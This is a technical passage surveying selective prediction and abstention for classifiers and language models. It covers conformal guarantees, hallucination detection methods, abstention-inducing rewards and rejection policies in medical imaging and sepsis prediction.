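With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A photograph with probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for horse gets the set {cat}, and one with 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gets {cat, dog}.

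The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption. The score of the new input's true label is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. In 90 of these ranks it is at or below the cutoff, so the set contains the true label with 90% probability. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are not calibrated.

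A poor score makes the sets less useful but doesn't break the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the procedure returns a random selection of labels, just large enough to include the true label 90% of the time.

### Average coverage and single-label sets

Researchers in this field call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage". We call it "set coverage" here to avoid confusion with the share of inputs accepted.

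The guarantee holds on average over all inputs and possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, set coverage varies from one calibration sample to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

Average coverage can hide complete failure on some inputs. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for 90% of patients and never for the other 10%, coverage is still 90%. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input without further assumptions. A developer can guarantee it for each of several known groups by running the procedure separately on each, but every group then needs its own calibration cases.

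An operator might decide to act only when the set holds a single label. The 90% does not apply to those cases. For a task with two classes, *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives their error rate as

(α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets,

when the overall error rate is exactly α. Suppose α is 10%, no sets are empty, 40% hold one label and 60% hold both. A set with both labels is never wrong, so all the errors fall on the single-label sets, and 10/40 = 25% of those are wrong.

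### Total loss and loss per deployed case

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, use conformal methods to control errors among the accepted predictions directly. Their framework, SCoRE, also handles losses between 0 and 1, such as the rescaled squared error of a numerical prediction. It offers two guarantees:

- Marginal deployment risk is the expected loss from deployed predictions, averaged over all cases, with rejected cases counting as zero. Keeping it below α keeps the expected total loss over m cases below α × m.
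- Selective deployment risk is the expected average loss per deployed prediction.

If a system deploys 10 of 100 predictions, each with a loss of 0.5, the total loss is 5, so the average is 0.05 over all cases and 0.5 over deployed ones. The marginal guarantee limits the average over all cases, which suits an organization with a fixed budget for losses, while the selective guarantee limits the average over deployed cases and suits a hospital that wants only low-risk predictions to reach its doctors.

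The rule for marginal risk is short. Let s be a score that predicts the loss, so that lower values look safer. The system deploys a new prediction if

(1 + total loss of the calibration cases with s no higher than the new case's) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 stands for the largest loss the new case could have. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the losses of the safer-looking calibration cases can total at most 4.

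To limit selective risk, the expected average loss among deployed cases, to α, SCoRE gives each new case an e-value E, a non-negative number constructed so that the expected value of loss × E is at most 1. A large E is evidence of a small loss. With m new cases, the system deploys the largest group of k cases whose e-values are all at least m/(α × k). For m = 100, α = 0.1 and k = 20, each deployed case needs an E of at least 50. Each deployed case adds loss/k to the average loss, and the cutoff makes this at most α × loss × E / m. The sum of these bounds over all m cases has an expected value of at most α, so the selective risk is also at most α.

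Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on three applications, averaging over 100 runs:

- For drug discovery, the loss was an estimate of how hard a compound is to make, charged only if the compound turned out inactive.
- For intensive care, it was the squared error in predicting how long a patient would stay.
- For chest X-ray reports written by an AI model, it was a weighted count of findings that the report missed or wrongly included. This test used only 100 calibration cases.

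The average loss stayed close to or below the target in all three, and the system still deployed a useful number of predictions. In simulations, it deployed far fewer with thresholds based on Hoeffding's inequality and a related method. However, those methods are designed to give a stronger guarantee, a bound that holds with high probability for the particular threshold chosen. SCoRE controls the expected loss, so the loss in any one batch can exceed α.

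### SafeGround and doubtful clicks

A rejected input still needs an answer, and *SafeGround*, by Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), gets one from a stronger model. The task is to find the point on a computer screen that matches an instruction, such as the button to click. The system samples ten answers from a small model and measures how widely they scatter. If the scatter is below a threshold, it accepts the small model's click. Otherwise, it uses Gemini 3 Pro.

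The team calibrated the threshold on 20% of a benchmark of 1,581 screenshots, using the binomial bound at 95% confidence, and tested it on the rest. The limit in the table is the highest error rate allowed among accepted clicks. AUROC measures how well the scatter separates the small model's correct clicks from its incorrect ones. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Small model | AUROC | Alone | Limit 34% | Limit 42% | Limit 50% |
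|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.753 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.802 | 41.6 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 47.9 |
| GTA1-7B | 0.634 | 46.9 | – | – | 50.0 |

Gemini alone scored 53.3%, so combining it with Holo1.5-7B beat either model by itself. Combining it with UI-TARS brought a negligible gain over Gemini alone, although the small model handled some of the clicks.

GTA1 is more accurate than UI-TARS, but its scatter is a poorer indicator of which clicks are wrong. As a result, UI-TARS met the limits of 34% and 42%, while no threshold for GTA1 met either. The calibration step therefore could not accept any of GTA1's clicks at those levels.

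The strictest limit in the table allows a third of accepted clicks to be wrong, which is far too many for the payment approvals that Wang and colleagues give as a reason for the work. The limit also does not cover the clicks passed to Gemini. The guarantee is weaker than stated, because the proof covers one fixed threshold, while the algorithm tries every calibration score and keeps the loosest one that passes, with no correction. The measured error rates stayed below the limits on average over 100 random splits, but that does not show that the limit holds in 95% of them. An ordered scan from a preset starting point would fix this weakness in the guarantee.

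### Guarantees when the data shift

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a threshold gives an error rate of 1% on accepted scans of adults and 9% on accepted scans of infants. If 5% of the accepted calibration scans show infants, the overall error rate is 1.4%. At a children's clinic where half of the accepted scans show infants, the same model and threshold give an error rate of 5%.

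If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, weights can correct for it. Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in the new data / probability of x in the calibration data.

Infants get a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and adults get 0.50/0.95 = 0.53, which gives the correct weighted error rate of 5%. Weighted conformal prediction applies such weights to the calibration scores before setting the cutoff. The correction assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between input and label does not. It also cannot correct for a kind of scan that never appeared in the calibration data, because there are no scores to weight.

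Weighting also reduces precision. With 1,000 calibration scans, the weighted estimate relies so heavily on the 50 infants that it is about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 190 scans. Developers also usually have to estimate the weights. Bai and Jin prove that SCoRE's guarantees hold for any sample size when the weights are known. For estimated weights, they prove the guarantees only in the limit of unlimited data, provided the estimates converge to the true weights. If the weights also meet a balancing condition based on a model of each input's expected loss, only the weights or that model must converge to the truth. Their drug experiments used estimated weights under an artificial shift, and the losses stayed under control.

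For gradual drift, a developer can give recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates cite a theorem that average set coverage is then at least

1 − α − 2 × Σ_i w_i × ε_i,

where w_i is the normalized weight of calibration case i and ε_i measures, from 0 to 1, how far its source differs from the new one. If every case with any weight has ε_i = 0.01, the loss is at most two percentage points. In their example of weather forecasts, a window of recent cases restored set coverage soon after an abrupt change. They could not compute the bound, though, because nobody can measure the ε_i there.

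Online methods drop the assumptions about the data and use feedback instead. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) adjusts the working error target α_t after each prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the target by 0.045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one set in ten misses. In the long run the share of misses approaches α for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses.

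A guarantee on average coverage over the long run still allows periods of poor coverage. For example, a method could reach 90% by returning every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods that don't require knowing the size of the shift, but converting them into statements about set coverage requires a smoothness assumption.

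The update also requires knowing the true label after each prediction, or at least whether the set contained it. A weather service learns the temperature the next day, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether an accepted diagnosis was right. Until then, the threshold cannot respond to the shift.

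## Language models and answers that should not be trusted

All the methods so far compare a confidence score with whether the answer is right. Both are easy to get from a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes free text, so one right answer can have many wordings, and someone has to judge whether each one is correct. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is false or unsupported.

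### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it applies a softmax to the logits for its whole vocabulary. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it depends on wording as well as content. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital is Paris" 20% and "Lyon" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, although the model names Paris 90% of the time.

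In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which the model answered with a single letter. Their largest models were well calibrated in this format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

The product also shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 40-token answer 0.13. Developers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, but this can hide a single low-probability token. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and the rest 0.99, the mean is 0.78 for five tokens and 0.96 for 40. The low-probability token may be a date that determines whether the answer is true. Using the lowest token probability as the score would catch it, but that score also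 drops when the model splits probability between two phrasings of the same answer.

### Asking the model

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even when token probabilities are unavailable. These numbers often cluster at a few high values, as GPT-5.2's round figures did in the earlier discussion of bins.

Kadavath and colleagues used a different form of self-evaluation, called P(True). The model first answers a question. The developer then gives it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of "True". The reply is a single token, so its probability depends much less on wording. Models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, but their judgments were more accurate when the prompt included several other answers they had sampled for the same question. Adding solved examples to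 the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC.

They also trained an extra output, P(IK), short for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. If 14 of 20 sampled answers are right, the training target for that question is 0.7. P(IK) partly carried over to new kinds of task but was poorly calibrated on them. In a comparison of two similarly capable models, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so P(IK) reflected more than the general difficulty of the questions. These models date from 2022 and had at most 52 billion parameters, so the results show that self-evaluation can work but not how well current models do it.

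### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure agreement in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten in their main tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model checks. "It's Paris" implies "It's a French city", but not the reverse, so these go in separate groups.
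3. Let p_k be the share of answers in group k, and compute the entropy −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and log 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.35. Entropy also depends on how the less common answers are divided among meanings. Groups of 7 and 3 have the same largest share as groups of 7, 2 and 1, but a lower entropy of 0.61. Ten samples give a rough estimate, since a meaning that the model produces 10% of the time will be missing from 35% of sets of ten.

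The method can weight the groups by token probabilities when these are available, though simple counting did about as well. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable because small changes in the model can greatly change sequence probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings and 0.698 for P(True).

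The method targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If a model learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times, the semantic entropy is zero and the method misses the error. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. In one example, the question was when a broadcaster's digital service had launched. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

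A long answer makes many claims, and two samples may differ only in which ones they mention. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of the answers to those questions. This takes many more model calls than checking one short answer.

### Probes on internal activations

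A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Once trained, it doesn't require sampling extra answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy, which requires sampling multiple answers to each training question. Farquhar and colleagues instead trained a probe to predict whether answers were right. It had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

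Information in a model's activations does not necessarily help predict its errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small language models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding 1. They trained a probe to distinguish altered problems from unaltered ones, then computed two AUROCs. The first measures how well the probe detects the inserted error. The second uses only the altered problems and measures whether the probe scores higher when the error changes the model's final answer from right to wrong.

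| Model | Probe, detecting the error | Probe, predicting failure | Best token-based score, detecting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The probe detects the inserted error almost perfectly but predicts failure no better than chance. The models' stated confidence does not predict failure either, because they use only two values on a scale of 0 to 10, and the error rates at those two values are indistinguishable.

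The failure result is narrow because Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect altered problems rather than failures, and every problem in the failure test was altered. A probe trained on failures might have found a useful signal in the same activations. The models were also weak at the task. Without reasoning, they solved only 23–31% of the unaltered problems.

Regenerating the step that the probe flagged reduced the share of altered problems on which it fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but did not improve accuracy. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected four of Llama-3.1-8B's answers without making any correct answers wrong, but took about ten times the usual computation.

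### Models that judge other models' answers

Checking free text by hand is slow, so developers often use a second model as a judge. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, a newer kind of judge that chooses between fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each. In October 2026 they compared five decision models, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, with the ordinary language model gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items.

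The results depended on the type of hallucination. The best decision model matched gpt-6-sol at finding statements that a supplied document did not support, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on good and bad responses) of 82.7%. It was less accurate than gpt-6-sol at finding violated instructions, with 71.1% against 78.9%.

All six judges were overconfident on average. ECE was 0.157 for gpt-6-sol, 0.187 for gpt-6-luna and between 0.083 and 0.136 for the other four. Among the decision models, confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73. These figures are not fully comparable, because gpt-6-sol wrote its own probability estimates while the decision models returned theirs through their interfaces.

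Liu and colleagues also report the share of each judge's errors that were made with a confidence of at least 0.9. It was 69% for gpt-6-sol, 47% for gpt-6-luna and 10% for a decision model called clef. These shares depend partly on how often each judge was that confident, which was in 88% of all verdicts for gpt-6-sol and only 25% for clef. The other 12% of gpt-6-sol's verdicts contained 31% of its errors, so errors were roughly three times as common among them as among its high-confidence verdicts. The ratio for clef was also about three. Confidence below 0.9 was therefore a similarly strong warning sign for both judges, but it was much less frequent for gpt-6-sol.

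Even imperfect confidence can help decide when to consult another judge. Liu and colleagues used the best decision model for most items and passed those it was least confident about to the next best. On three of the five types of hallucination, this matched or exceeded gpt-6-sol's balanced accuracy at 1–3% of its cost. It helped little with logical contradictions and violated instructions, where confidence was least reliable.

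### How judge errors and answer length distort AUROC

A judge's mistakes also affect the measured quality of any confidence score tested against its verdicts. Let A be the true AUROC of the score, a the share of answers passed by the judge that are really right, and b the share of failed answers that are really wrong. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1).

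Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can lead to different measured AUROCs for the same confidence score. On statements checked against a document, gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the others. A decision model called pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. Suppose each judges 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and the confidence score has a true AUROC of 0.90. The measured AUROC would be 0.72 with gpt-6-sol's error rates and 0.81 with pplx's.

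If the judge's mistakes are correlated with the confidence score, the measured AUROC can also be too high. Answer length can cause this, because long answers have low total probabilities and may be harder to match to a short reference answer. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 70 of each are right. All the short answers get the same confidence score, and all the long answers get the same lower score. The score is unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the judge wrongly fails 30 of the correct long answers and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC is 0.65. Computing AUROC separately for short and long answers would reveal the problem, since it would be 0.5 in both groups.

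Length can also be a warning sign, since an answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. A score that depends on length may therefore rank answers well without measuring doubt about any particular claim. Testing the score on answers of similar length would show how much information it adds beyond length.

### Better calibration without safer acceptance

The judging problem does not arise for models that classify program code, because each label is either right or wrong. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 13 uncertainty measures on seven such models, which detected security vulnerabilities and other defects. They applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a form of temperature scaling, then measured calibration and selective prediction.

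A correction that preserves the order of the scores does not change which inputs are accepted at a given coverage, so confident mistakes are still accepted. For CodeBERT, isotonic regression cut the ECE of an entropy-based score from 12.9% to 2.2% on the vulnerability task, but the area under the accuracy-rejection curve stayed near 0.754. On the defect task, the same correction lowered the ECE of scores based on mutual information to between 0.1% and 0.95%, but their area under the curve was only 0.772–0.843, compared with 0.915–0.928 for stronger confidence-based scores.

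Isotonic regression creates ties between scores, which Rathnasuriya and Yang call "bucket collapse". These ties also make thresholds harder to use. Suppose 400 code fragments with scores from 0.70 to 0.90 all receive a corrected score of 0.80. A threshold of 0.80 accepts all of them, and 0.81 accepts none. A team with time to review only 200 would have to pick them arbitrarily, unless it had kept the original scores.

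Some other findings depend on how the study applied the methods. Temperature scaling raised CodeBERT's ECE from 14.6% to 20.3% on the vulnerability task, but Rathnasuriya and Yang divided the uncertainty score, rather than the logits, by the temperature, so the result isn't evidence against ordinary temperature scaling. They also computed ECE for quantities that are not probabilities, such as mutual information, so the very high values before correction, up to 72%, partly reflect a mismatch of scale.

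They advise first defining the harmful error, such as labelling a vulnerable function safe, and then choosing a threshold that keeps that error rare among accepted predictions.

### Why scoring encourages guessing

A language model can also reject a question by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

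They trace the errors partly to the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict the next token. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Later training can reduce the rate by teaching the model to abstain, but developers have little reason to do this when models are scored on accuracy.

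Penalizing errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores 0, then by Chow's rule a model should answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of L = 3 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

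A test of this idea used four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When the questions did not mention scoring, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so models would have scored better on an accuracy benchmark without it. When the questions stated penalties for errors, the method raised every model's score. With no penalty for errors, the second step instead picked the better of the two answers, so that comparison tests a different method.

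Without the second answer, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

Evidence on newer models is thin. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 and since superseded, had a record accuracy of 57% on the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining nearly nine times out of ten.

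OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Abstaining on every question would prevent them, but it is harder for a model to abstain only when its answer would be wrong.

### Training a model to abstain

Several methods teach a model when to abstain. In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) build selective prediction into fine-tuning, so the model learns to perform well on the questions it chooses to answer. They report a better balance between coverage and usefulness than standard methods on tests of trivia, common sense and medical concepts. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) argue that a single confidence value for a whole set of sampled answers is too coarse to teach a model the limits of its knowledge, and replace it with a more detailed reward.

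Other methods reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. With y = 1 for a right answer, y = 0 for a wrong one and stated confidence s, the reward is

y − (s − y)².

In RLCR, an answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the true probability of being right, so the method encourages calibration.

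Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, instead base the reward on the order of the confidence scores. Their method, RLSR, pools many answers and ranks them from least to most confident, using the model's stated confidence. RLSR rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones by an amount that increases with rank, using the same weights as AURC. With four answers, the amounts are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a mistake is about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident.

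The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions that require combining several facts. The first three columns of numbers show results on similar questions, and the last shows the average AURC on six other datasets.

| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy at 10% coverage | AURC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
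| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

RLCR is by far the best calibrated, but RLSR is better at selective prediction. Accuracy was similar after training with RLCR, with RLSR or for correctness only, so most of RLSR's gain came from better ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence. Luo and colleagues confirmed this on questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. Average confidence was 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones after training for correctness only, 0.45 and 0.39 with RLCR, and 0.89 and 0.52 with RLSR.

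A test on medical exam questions shows how far this is from practical use. Luo and colleagues set a target accuracy of 75% and chose each model's threshold on validation data. Of the 1,273 test questions, the RLSR model answered 3.0% (about 38) with 78.9% accuracy, and the RLCR model answered 1.4% (about 18) with 72.2% accuracy. One more right answer would have put the RLCR model above the target. The RLSR model's true accuracy on the questions it accepted could be as low as about 65%, by the exact binomial bound. Its threshold was already at a stated confidence of 1.0, so an operator who wanted fewer errors could not raise it.

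## Rejection in deployed systems

The tests so far end when a system accepts or rejects an input. In a deployed system, a person or another model then has to handle each rejected input, and the final error rate depends on how well they do.

### One scan from score to decision

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a system that sorts ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. Five networks each estimate the probability that a nodule is malignant. The system then decides in two steps:

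1. It measures the networks' disagreement by mutual information, as described earlier. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the image goes to a radiologist.
2. Otherwise it looks at the average probability. A very low value leads to a suggestion of no biopsy and a very high one to a recommended biopsy. Anything in between goes to a radiologist.

Suppose the five networks give probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The average is 0.74 and the disagreement is 0.019. In one of the study's five test rounds, the disagreement threshold was 0.010, so the image would be sent to a radiologist. If all five networks had given 0.74, the disagreement would be zero, but the image would still be sent to a radiologist because that round required a probability of 0.92 to recommend a biopsy. Another round, which set its thresholds on a different 400 images, required only 0.55, so the system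 would have recommended a biopsy.

The effect of rejection depends on the radiologist who reads the rejected scans. Suppose a model labels 1,000 scans and rejects 200 of its predictions, 30% of which are wrong. Of the 800 it accepts, 2% are wrong.

| What happens to the 200 rejected scans | Errors among accepted | Errors among rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic uses the model's labels anyway | 16 | 60 | 76 |
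| Reviewers read all 200 and get 5% wrong | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Reviewers read all 200 and get 15% wrong | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Reviewers read all 200 and get 35% wrong | 16 | 70 | 86 |
| Reviewers have time for 100 and get 15% wrong; the rest keep the model's labels | 16 | 45 | 61 |

Rejection reduces errors only if the reviewers do better than the model on the rejected scans. Their accuracy on ordinary scans is a poor guide, because an image that is ambiguous for the model is often ambiguous for people too. Showing reviewers the model's label can also make them less accurate. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) cites evidence that wrong predictions can mislead even experts. When reviewers run out of time, the clinic must either use doubtful labels or make patients wait.

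### Frozen thresholds on new thyroid images

Most medical studies of rejection are retrospective. Researchers run the system on stored cases with known answers, and nobody acts on the results. In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores this way on six medical image datasets. Errors could be detected clearly better than chance on every dataset, with AUROCs above 0.75, but no score consistently beat the MSP. The trust score did badly on two datasets where the classes overlapped in the network's feature space.

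Sadib and colleagues tested a complete rejection policy. They developed it on TN5000, which has 5,000 images, 71% of them malignant. They then froze a version of the system, including all its thresholds, and applied it to 614 images from another collection, TN3K, 38% of them malignant. In the table, an "80% gate" is a disagreement threshold that let through 80% of the images used to set it. The team had chosen the 50% gate as the main policy for TN3K.

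| | TN5000, 80% gate | TN3K, 80% gate | TN3K, 50% gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| Recommended biopsies where the nodule was malignant | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |

On TN5000, the system suggested no biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules. Without rejection and with a cut-off of 0.5, it would have missed about 180. But it also sent 708 malignant nodules for review. No radiologist read them for the study, so nobody knows how many would have received the right diagnosis.

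The disagreement between networks contributed little to this result. A policy based on the MSP, which here depends only on the average probability, sent a similar share of images to review and wrongly cleared 0.14% of malignant nodules instead of 0.39%. It also ranked errors better, with an AURC of 0.031 against 0.045. Even single networks had an average AURC of 0.032. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) measured a larger gain from ensembles on images of cervical cells. Combining two networks cut AURC by 43% compared with the best single one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

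On TN3K, the AUROC for telling malignant from benign nodules fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and the ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The system did react to the unfamiliar images, sending twice the share to review at the same gate. A clinic that had hired radiologists for the original rate would have had twice the expected review work.

The accepted predictions also got worse. Part of the fall from 95.1% to 62.4% comes from the lower share of malignant nodules in TN3K, which alone would have lowered the figure to about 83% if the system had treated malignant and benign nodules exactly as it did on TN5000. The rest comes from poorer predictions. All six suggestions against biopsy were correct, but with so few cases, the true error rate could be as high as 39% by the exact binomial bound.

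Loosening the gate did not reliably reduce the number of images sent to review either. The policy with a 90% gate sent 74% of TN3K images to review, more than the policy with an 80% gate. Each policy also had its own probability thresholds, and stricter thresholds can offset the effect of a looser gate.

### When rejection makes the measured results worse

Rejection can lower a model's scores even on familiar data. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) used intensive-care records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions a patient had. They rejected the predictions with the highest entropy and averaged the results over levels of coverage. For MedFuse, a model that combines records and X-rays, the AUROC for separating patients with a condition from those without it fell from 0.739 to 0.705. Four other models also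 did worse with rejection.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the poor results after rejection to poor calibration in the rarer class, here the patients who have the condition. MedFuse had an ECE of 2.1% overall, but 49.2% among patients with the condition and 8.9% among the others. Across conditions, a higher ECE in the rarer class was correlated with worse results after rejection.

But this measure does not isolate calibration, because it groups patients by their true diagnosis. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its error by this measure is 90% among the patients who have the condition. A model that poorly distinguishes patients who have a condition from those who don't will score badly even if it is well calibrated.

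A drop in AUROC also does not prove that rejection did harm. Suppose 900 patients have a 2% risk of a condition, 100 have a 40% risk, and the model estimates both risks correctly. It predicts "no" for everyone, so it is wrong on 58 patients, or 5.8%, and its AUROC is 0.81. Entropy is highest for the 100 patients at 40%, so the system rejects them first. The remaining 900 all have the same score, so the AUROC on the accepted predictions falls to 0.5, even though only 2% of those predictions are wrong. The reviewers receive 40 of the 58 patients who have the condition, as a hospital would want.

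The study still gives good reason to check each condition separately. In the same example, the system wrongly predicts that 18 patients with the condition don't have it, and an average over 25 conditions could hide a much larger number of these errors. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised MedFuse's average AUROC with rejection to 0.764, while temperature scaling left it at 0.705. However, the weighting worsened overall ECE from 2.1% to 4.9%, and its gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

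### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hourly vital signs, laboratory results and other records. It is designed to withhold predictions when a patient is unlike those in its training data or when the patient's data are faulty or incomplete.

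COMPOSER uses a form of conformal prediction to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than to build sets of labels. It stores two reference sets of internal features, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each new hour of data, it measures how dissimilar the features are to each set, then computes the share of stored examples that are at least as dissimilar. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, the result is "indeterminate". With 1,000 examples in each set, at most 50 in each would be as dissimilar as the new data.

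In tests on stored data from the intensive care unit of a second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network. The two models differ in more than rejection, so the comparison cannot show what rejection contributed. The false alarm rates are also hard to reconcile with the share of alarms that were correct, which was 23.0% for the simpler network and 24.3% for COMPOSER. For both sets of figures to hold, the simpler network would also have had to raise about six times as many correct alarms as COMPOSER.

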